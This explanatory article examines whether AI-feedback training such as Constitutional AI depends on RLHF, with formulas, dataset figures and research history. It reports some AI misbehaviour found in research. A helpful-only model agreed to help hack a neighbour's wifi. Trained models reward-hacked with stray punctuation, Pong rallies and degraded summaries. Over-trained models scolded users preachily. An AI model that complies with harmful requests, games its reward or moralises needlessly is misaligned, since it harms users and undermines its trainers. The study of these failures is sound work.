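# Do AI-feedback training methods depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback?

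## How models are trained on human feedback and on AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this procedure but takes some or all of the judgments from a language model. Its best-known form is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022. It is named after its "constitution", a short list of written principles that a model uses to critique, revise or compare responses.

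Published descriptions differ on whether AI-feedback methods still need RLHF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, describes RLAIF as an alternative that "does not depend on human annotation". *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term RLAIF, presents its contribution as a way "to utilize a helpful RLHF model". Both descriptions can be right, because "depend" has at least three senses here.

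*Direct use* means that the training pipeline includes RLHF models or RLHF data. Anthropic's first Constitutional AI system is an example, because a model already trained with RLHF wrote the responses used to train the new model.

*Inheritance* means that human preferences reach the new model through whatever judges its responses. Suppose a start-up has no human comparisons, and trains its model using a commercial chatbot's picks between pairs of responses. If the chatbot's developer trained it with RLHF, the preferences of the developer's crowdworkers influence the picks and therefore the start-up's model.

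*Historical order* concerns whether anyone could have invented AI-feedback training without RLHF coming first. Interconnects' *Beyond human data*, an early newsletter post on the subject, describes RLAIF as a "descendent" of RLHF. A laboratory could run RLAIF today without using an RLHF model or any human comparisons, but it would still be following a method that other researchers had developed for human labels.

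A system can depend on RLHF in one sense but not in another. Lee and colleagues used labeler models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, which limits what the labelers could inherit from RLHF. But the responses they labeled came from comparison datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had built for RLHF, with the human labels set aside.

### From base model to assistant

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain and scraps of calendar text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other further training, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

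The usual first step in training an assistant is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. A model that has had SFT on instructions and responses is an *instruction-tuned model*, whether or not RLHF follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used SFT for InstructGPT, a set of assistants built from the base model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts.

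Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate. The second step therefore collects comparisons rather than demonstrations. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time for about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the later steps have to allow for noisy labels.

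In the third step, a *preference model*, which many papers call a reward model, learns to predict the results of the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its last layer and trained it to output one number for each prompt and response. The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers prompts that have no human labels (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the preference model scores the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

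Not every version includes all four steps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used no human demonstrations and treated only the comparisons, the preference model and the reinforcement learning as essential. They collected two sets of comparisons. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful response. For the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful response. Anthropic also ran RLHF on the helpfulness comparisons alone to make *helpful-only models*, which have learned to be helpful but have had no training to refuse harmful requests. It found these models far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both sets.

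### The formulas

Preference models usually rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that the labeler, human or AI, prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

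Equal scores predict that the labeler will choose each response 50% of the time. A score difference of 1.0 predicts that the labeler will choose the higher-scoring response $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$ of the time, and a difference of 2.0 predicts 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these predictions, so comparisons can show only how responses score relative to each other, as Liu and colleagues explain. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point themselves by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

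To fit the scores to the data, researchers minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(d_i), \qquad d_i = r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

Here, $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\phi$ denotes the preference model's parameters, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. In comparison $i$, the labeler saw prompt $x_i$, chose response $y_i^{+}$ and rejected $y_i^{-}$, and $d_i$ is the preference model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. If the preference model scores one response 1.0 higher than the other, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging when the labeler chose the higher-scored response, and 1.31 when the labeler chose the other.

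Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the assistant's adjustable numbers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The first term is the average score (written $\mathbb{E}$) over prompts and the assistant's own responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses, which measures how far the assistant has drifted from the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the assistant has become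 ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response, that response's score falls by $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

The penalty is used because a preference model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Without it, the assistant can learn to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Even with a penalty, Lee and colleagues found stray full stops and spaces at the ends of summaries, both from models trained on human labels and from models trained on AI labels, and suspected reward hacking.

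### One loss for both kinds of label

A language model can do the labeling in place of people. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues set the task as a multiple-choice question. They give the model a conversation, one principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), then read off the probability it gives to each option. The two probabilities, scaled to add up to one, form a *soft label*, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A single human choice gives a *hard label* of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the other.

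Let $d$ be the score difference $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. With the soft label as target, the loss on this pair is

$$\ell(d) = -0.8 \log \sigma(d) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.8$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, that is, at

$$d = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

The loss is lowest at that point because its slope is negative below it and positive above it. If a preference model starts with a difference of 1.0 between the two scores, it predicts 73%, below the 80% target, and its loss is 0.513. Training then increases the difference to 1.39, which lowers the loss to 0.500.

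Suppose instead that ten crowdworkers compare the same two responses and eight of them choose A. Averaging the ordinary hard-label loss over their ten choices gives the same expression, with the same minimum at $\log 4$. The formula is the same whether the 0.8 came from a vote among people or from a model's output probabilities. Bai and colleagues therefore describe everything after the labeling as "exactly the same as RLHF".

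Any dependence on RLHF must therefore come from outside the mathematics. It can come from the source of the labels, from the models that write the responses or are the starting point for training, or from the knowledge that led researchers to expect the procedure to work.

The confidence of the labels still affects results in practice. In Anthropic's experiments, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. When the labeler reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to a narrower range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more. By the arithmetic above, a cap of 80% limits the target score difference to $\log 4$, and a cap of 60% limits it to $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

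### What changes when a model supplies the judgments

The most obvious change is that comparisons cost less. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. The instructions also become text that a researcher can edit. To change what counts as harmless, Anthropic could rewrite a principle and run the labeler again, whereas RLHF would have needed new human labels.

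Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. In the loss above, random disagreement pulls the target towards 50% and shrinks the score difference, which more data can partly fix. Systematic errors carry over into the scores, and more labels from the same labeler don't correct them. Lee and colleagues measured one such error, a bias towards the response in a particular position. When they showed the same two summaries in both orders, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest version. To counter this bias, they asked twice, reversing the order, and averaged the two answers.

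A model's judgment can also serve as the reward without any comparisons. In the variant that Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the labeler rates each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If 7 and 8 are equally likely, for example, the average before rescaling is 7.5. This removes the preference model and the Bradley–Terry formula. It also avoids a weakness of the standard procedure, in which the preference model learns from the starting model's responses and becomes less reliable as the assistant's responses move away from them. Newer training recipes extend the idea with rubrics, which are checklists written for a single prompt, and a model grades each response against them. Rubrics grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where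 the reward comes from checking the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, without using anyone's preferences.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes the preference model by another route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the KL-penalised objective. For a given score $r$, the best possible assistant is

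$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

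Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference of their scores, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the preference-model loss, with the assistant in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\hat{d}_i), \qquad \hat{d}_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{+} \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_\theta(y_i^{-} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{+} \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{-} \mid x_i)}$$

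The fraction divides the assistant's odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one by the same odds for the starting model.

The assistant now learns directly from the comparisons, and the change in its own probabilities serves as the score. The earlier soft label is still the target. With $\beta = 0.5$, the assistant meets a target of 80% for response A when the odds of A against response B are sixteen times what they were in the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

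DPO still needs comparisons, which can come from people or models. Lambert attributes much of DPO's early spread to UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of AI-generated preferences. DPO on human comparisons is not RLHF in the strict sense, since it involves no reinforcement learning. But it trains the model on the same human preferences, so a developer who has stopped using RLHF may still be buying human comparisons.

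| Method | Source of judgments | Separate preference model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | A model, wholly or in part | Yes | Yes |
| Direct RLAIF | A model's scores | No | Yes |
| DPO | People or a model | No | No |

### Human data that is not RLHF

In RLHF, a preference model learns from people's judgments of a model's responses. People also shape models in other ways. They write the text that a base model learns from. The InstructGPT contractors wrote demonstrations before they ranked any responses, and a developer could stop after the demonstrations and have an instruction-tuned model without RLHF. Anthropic's researchers wrote the constitution's principles and the worked examples that showed the AI labeler its task, and crowdworkers wrote many of the prompts.

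People also judged the finished models in both the Anthropic and the Google experiments, and the main claims of both papers rest on those judgments. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether AI feedback worked without using them in training. A method can therefore need people at several points without needing RLHF, and evidence that AI feedback requires human input does not by itself show that it requires human comparisons.

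Human comparisons can influence a model even if it is trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models this way, but they chose which version to keep by its score from a preference model trained on human comparisons. Readers can't tell from the label "instruction-tuned" whether a released model was influenced in this way unless the developer also explains how it chose that version.

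## What the first Constitutional AI system took from RLHF

Anthropic's first Constitutional AI system used no human labels for harmlessness, but it relied on RLHF at several other steps. An RLHF model wrote every response in the system's fine-tuning data, and crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness supplied about 43% of the comparisons for its preference model. In the main experiments, a base model produced the harmlessness labels, so that step did not use RLHF.

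Bai and colleagues started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and wanted to produce a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful responses. In the supervised stage, the helpful-only model rewrote its own harmful answers, and a base model was trained to imitate the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI labeler compared pairs of responses for harmlessness, and the comparisons were then used in the usual RLHF procedure.

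### The supervised stage

Anthropic first needed prompts likely to produce harmful answers. It used 182,831. Crowdworkers had written 42,496, and a base model prompted with a few examples generated the other 140,335.

The human-written prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the main source, 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers didn't know which of four kinds of model they were talking to. About 70% of the attempts were against models that hadn't been trained on human comparisons and had only a prompt to make them behave like an assistant. Another 10% were against models that generated sixteen responses and showed the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. The remaining 7,871 attempts, or 20%, were against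 RLHF models.

A prompt in this dataset is a partial conversation that can include the model's earlier replies, so RLHF models probably wrote some of the text in the prompts. This dependence is minor, because a request for help with a burglary works as a test regardless of which model first received it. Bai and colleagues left the same crowdworkers' harm labels out of the constitutional training.

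In the paper's worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model agrees and recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then ask the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The researchers pair this revision with the original question to make a training example, leaving out the first answer and the critique.

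The helpful-only model went through this cycle four times for each prompt, producing about 731,000 revisions in total. Each cycle used one of sixteen principles, drawn at random, and each principle paired a request for a critique with a request for a revision. One principle, for example, concerns whether the answer would be inappropriate for young children, and another concerns gender bias. The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples before the instructions.

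Some parts of this process mattered less than the description suggests. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made smaller changes. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. When Bai and colleagues asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse but large models did almost as well. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but didn't raise the harmlessness scores. The helpful-only model therefore mainly contributed the fairly basic ability to rewrite an answer on request.

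To keep the new model useful, the researchers added ordinary requests to the training data. They sampled two responses from the helpful-only model for each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts from crowdworkers, about 271,000 responses in all. Together with the revisions, this made roughly a million training examples, and the helpful-only model generated the answer in every one.

The model that learned from these examples was a pretrained base model, according to the paper's methods section. The abstract is misleading because it refers to fine-tuning "the original model", which could mean the helpful-only model. The new assistant thus took none of its parameters from an RLHF model, but it learned to answer by imitating one. This is still direct use of RLHF, since the examples reflected the RLHF model's habits of tone, length and helpfulness.

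Crowdworkers found the resulting supervised model more helpful and more harmless than the base model, but less helpful than Anthropic's RLHF models. It was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the model trained with RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The reinforcement learning stage

The supervised model next wrote two responses to each red-team prompt, and the labeler judged which was less harmful. In the main runs, the labeler was a base model prompted with some hand-written examples of the task and one principle drawn at random from a second set of sixteen. One of these principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". These judgments used no RLHF model and no human comparisons.

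In other runs, the labeler reasoned step by step before choosing. For these runs, Bai and colleagues switched to the helpful-only model, because it generally wrote better reasoning, and reworded the question as a chat. These harmlessness labels did come from an RLHF model, but its human training data concerned only helpfulness.

The base-model labeler's probabilities could serve directly as soft labels because they were reasonably well calibrated on test questions. When it gave an option 80%, that option was right roughly 80% of the time. The step-by-step labeler's probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 to use this way, and without the clamp to 40–60%, the final models learned to give more extreme responses. Neither the soft labels nor the clamp required human labels, since both used the labeler's own output.

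Human comparisons entered the system through the preference model, which was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues call this model a hybrid. They followed the training process from their earlier RLHF project, which included an intermediate phase of training on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

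RLHF models also contributed to the human comparisons. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in their paper on that earlier project. In 44,000, crowdworkers judged responses from a model that had only learned to imitate the effect of a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In another 52,000, they judged responses that an early preference model had picked as the best of several. The last 22,000 came from a phase that used RLHF models, which Anthropic retrained about once a week. On these figures, human preferences had already shaped the responses in more than 60% of the comparisons, though the proportions may differ in the Constitutional AI set, which is somewhat larger.

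The number of human comparisons also exactly matches the number of helpfulness prompts in the supervised stage. Anthropic most likely used one dataset twice, first for its prompts alone and then with the crowdworkers' choices included. The helpful-only model had also learned from helpfulness comparisons, so crowdworkers' preferences influenced the final assistant through both the text it imitated and the preference model that scored its responses.

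The second route was necessary because a preference model trained only to judge harm has no basis for scoring an assistant lower when it answers every question with "I don't know," which is harmless but unhelpful. In the earlier project, preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other.

During reinforcement learning, the supervised model answered about 1.28 million prompts, about 14% of which crowdworkers had written. The algorithm and its settings came unchanged from the earlier project. One of those settings, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, had little effect. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence it multiplied was usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered a score by less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5% under the Bradley–Terry formula.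 Bai and colleagues had already suggested in their earlier paper that the penalty might be unnecessary.

The table lists the inputs at each step. "RLHF data" here means human comparisons of model responses.

| Step | What Anthropic used | RLHF model? | RLHF data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 from crowdworkers, 140,335 from a base model | Probably in some conversations | No |
| Answers, critiques and revisions | Helpful-only model | Yes | No |
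| Answers to 135,296 helpfulness prompts | Helpful-only model | Yes | Probably the prompts, without the choices |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model | Only as author of the text | No |
| Pairs of responses to compare | Supervised model | No | No |
| Harmlessness labels, main runs | Base model with worked examples | No | No |
| Harmlessness labels, step-by-step runs | Helpful-only model | Yes | No |
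| Preference model | 182,831 AI and 135,296 human comparisons | In some of the responses compared | Yes, about 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | Supervised model, with settings from the earlier project | No | Through the preference model |

### The claim that the method used no human feedback

Summaries of Constitutional AI often leave out the human comparisons. For example, *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids* (2023), a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that an AI answers questions, rewrites its answers to be more ethical and then learns from the rewritten versions. The post doesn't mention that the process starts with an RLHF model or that it uses human helpfulness labels.

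Anthropic's wording encourages this reading. The abstract, which also appears on Anthropic's web page for the paper, includes the sentence "The only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's later explanation for the public, contrasts values that come from a constitution with those "determined implicitly via large-scale human feedback". Both statements fairly describe how the first system learned about harm, but they don't describe how it learned to be helpful.

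Other passages are more exact. In their discussion, Bai and colleagues write that they "still relied on human supervision in the form of helpfulness labels". Anthropic claims only, in a policy memo of April 2023, that the method "partly replaces RLHF". In short, the system learned harmlessness without human labels for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues excluded human harm labels only from training. To compare the revisions with the original answers, they scored both with preference models trained entirely on human feedback, including human judgments of harm. They explain in a footnote that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but chose to leave out the human labels for harmlessness because they wanted to show that the technique worked.

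### How well the system worked

Before training anything, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could recognise the better of two responses. Anthropic's researchers had earlier written 221 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses, and had chosen the better response in each pair themselves. Models were already scoring well over 90% on these, so the researchers added 217 harder conversations, for a total of 438. Most of the new conversations tested subtle points about harm, and in some an evasive response was the wrong choice.

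The test compared preference models, trained on several hundred thousand human labels to score responses, with language models that answered a multiple-choice question. The language models improved with size but did not quite match the preference models, so the base model was a somewhat weaker judge than the models it was partly replacing. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger language models considerably, and averaging over five lines of reasoning helped a little more. Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, to be competitive with the preference models. The answers counted as correct were Anthropic researchers' opinions, and in the earlier project those researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

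The main results come from crowdworkers who compared finished models. Each worker held a conversation in which two models both replied at every turn, and chose the better reply. Anthropic collected 10,274 of these choices for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 snapshots of models at different points in training. It then converted them to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the scores of models A and B:

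$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A gap of 174 Elo points equals a preference-score difference of 1.0, and a gap of 100 points predicts that people will choose the higher-rated model 64% of the time.

At 52 billion parameters, the final constitutional models were more harmless than the supervised model and both kinds of RLHF model, but they lost a little helpfulness. The version with the step-by-step labeler was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version with the base-model labeler. Bai and colleagues claim that the constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The policy memo goes further, describing them as both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF, which fits poorly with the paper's own mention of lost helpfulness.

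The comparison with human harm labels was also not quite fair. Anthropic told the workers in this test that, when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that dodged the question. The workers whose labels had trained the RLHF model had no such instruction, and their choices had probably rewarded evasion. The test workers therefore judged the RLHF model by a different standard from the one it had learned, and human labels collected under the new instruction might have narrowed the gap. The experiment shows that AI labels with well-chosen principles beat an older set of human labels, but it doesn't show that AI labels are better in general.

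A second measure gave similar results. Anthropic trained a language model to predict how crowdworkers would rate the success of an attack on a scale from 0 to 4, then applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 red-team prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the constitutional models and the RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful. Bai and colleagues caution that different workers may use such a scale differently.

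Models trained with too much reinforcement learning scolded people who asked harmful questions, or ended their answers with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers edited some of the constitution's principles so that the labeler would avoid responses that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Using all sixteen principles instead of one also made the preference model's scores more robust. The researchers judged these fixes by reading samples, so people's opinions of the responses still influenced the system's behaviour, though through the wording of the principles rather than through comparisons.

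None of these experiments removed the RLHF inputs. Every constitutional model had learned from the helpful-only model's writing, and its preference model had learned from the 135,296 human comparisons. The results are good evidence that a model can supply the harmlessness labels when those other inputs are in place. The experiments came closest to testing whether RLHF is necessary by using a base model as the labeler in some runs and an RLHF model in others. The final models were much the same, but the question format, the reasoning and the clamping changed along with the labeler.

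### What the design required and what was convenient

The supervised stage needs a model that can answer a request, criticise the answer and rewrite it. Bai and colleagues introduce this model as "a helpful RLHF model, any model trained to follow instructions". The phrase is loose, but it most naturally means that any instruction-following model would do, including one that had learned only from demonstrations. Bai and colleagues didn't try such a model, so the paper doesn't show how much better or worse the revisions would have been.

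It makes sense that Anthropic started from a helpful-only model trained with RLHF. Its earlier project had used no human demonstrations, and RLHF had greatly improved its models' ability to follow instructions. A helpful-only model was also convenient because it tried to answer almost anything, whereas a model that gave stock refusals to sensitive questions would probably have produced many first drafts with little to revise.

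The reinforcement learning stage needs a labeler, and in the main runs a base model with worked examples was good enough. The stage also needs a signal that rewards helpfulness, for the reasons given above. The procedure allowed AI labels for helpfulness too, but Anthropic already had a large set of human comparisons and used those. Bai and colleagues expected that a later system could do without the human comparisons, but left that to future work.

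The procedure is the hardest part of RLHF to remove from the design. The supervised stage can run without it, and Bai and colleagues note that this makes the stage easier for other developers to copy. But that stage alone produced a model less helpful than either RLHF model and less harmless than the one trained for both qualities. The larger gains came from the preference model and the reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic reused its existing methods almost unchanged. The two papers credit the same two engineers, Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse, with building the core software for reinforcement learning.

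## The case that RLHF had to come first

RLHF took about seven years to develop, and some of its developers later built Constitutional AI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2017 paper on the first experiments, which used simulated robots and video games. He also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on language models and the 2022 Constitutional AI paper. The argument that RLHF had to come first is that each project supplied something the next one needed, and AI feedback came late in the series.

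### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015. Other researchers had already trained machines on people's ratings and rankings, but only for small problems. Christiano says most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Learning an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play, too much for people to watch and score.

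Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by asking people about less than 1% of the system's activity. People saw two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and its scores served as the reward for everything the system did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons brought the method close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no true score, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

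AI-feedback training kept this arrangement. The 2017 experiments also showed that the timing of the comparisons matters. When all of them came from the start of training, the learned score captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They built the preference model from the language model, trained with PPO and added the penalty for drifting from the starting model, three features that Constitutional AI shares. Labelers chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book, and the model learned from 5,000 of these choices to write in a more cheerful or more descriptive style. People preferred its text to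 the original model's at least 86% of the time.

The results were worse for summarization. After 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

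For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore changed how they worked with labelers. They sent out comparisons in large batches, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned from 64,832 comparisons to write summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from demonstrations. The researchers couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of new demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would have done if the same labour had gone into demonstrations.

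"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also measured what happens when a model is trained too hard to score well on a preference model. Its summaries first improved and then got worse, until the preference model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Later AI-feedback work drew on this finding and on some of the paper's data, which Google used in its RLAIF study.

At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked at how far simpler methods could go. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them in front of each new request. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models with this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The researchers then trained the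 effect of the prompt into the model, a technique they call *context distillation*. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is any text that might follow it, $P_0$ is the original model and $P_\theta$ is the new one, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,P_\theta(X)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero when the new model, without the prompt, gives every text the same probability as the original model does with the prompt.

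Askell and colleagues also compared learning from preferences with learning by imitation. Learning from preferences worked much better when responses could be ranked along a scale, as with the quality of a summary, but made little difference when answers were either right or wrong. To reduce the number of human labels needed, they first trained preference models on public data, such as the popularity of Stack Exchange answers and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as vandalism. This helped large models a lot when only 500 or 5,000 labeled pairs were available.

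Anthropic reused most of this work. The distilled model wrote the responses for its early helpfulness comparisons, and the preference model in Constitutional AI went through the same preliminary training on public data. The goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant also came from the 2021 project, as did the first 221 of the test conversations that Anthropic later used to check its AI labeler.

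OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant, both from early 2022, extended RLHF from single tasks to general requests. Christiano recalls that the summarisation team refined RLHF until it seemed ready for products, and that some members then began the work that led to InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Like InstructGPT, Constitutional AI uses supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but a model writes the demonstrations. It took much more from Anthropic's assistant, including the helpfulness comparisons, the procedure for training the preference model and the settings for reinforcement learning.

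### Why AI feedback might have needed RLHF

In 2023, Christiano published a defence of his RLHF research against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that the work was worth doing early, which is a weaker claim than saying later methods would have been impossible without it. But his arguments are also the best reasons to think RLHF had to come first.

Christiano's main reason is that more ambitious proposals for training AI share RLHF's ingredients. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In *recursive reward modelling*, assistants trained on human evaluations help people to evaluate more capable ones. Both need a way to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, and Christiano says his team couldn't have built anything more elaborate until it had one. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs show how little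 human feedback this can take. Each run produced two million responses, but in the style experiments 5,000 human choices were enough, or one for every 400 responses, with the preference model judging the rest.

Constitutional AI has the same structure, with an AI labeler in place of the overseer. Askell and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that schemes in which models train or evaluate each other might ultimately depend on the quality of preference models. Bai and colleagues describe RLHF as a step towards AI supervision, because the reward during reinforcement learning comes from a preference model and not directly from a person. On this view, a model already did most of the judging in RLHF, and Constitutional AI used a model for part of the judging that people still did.

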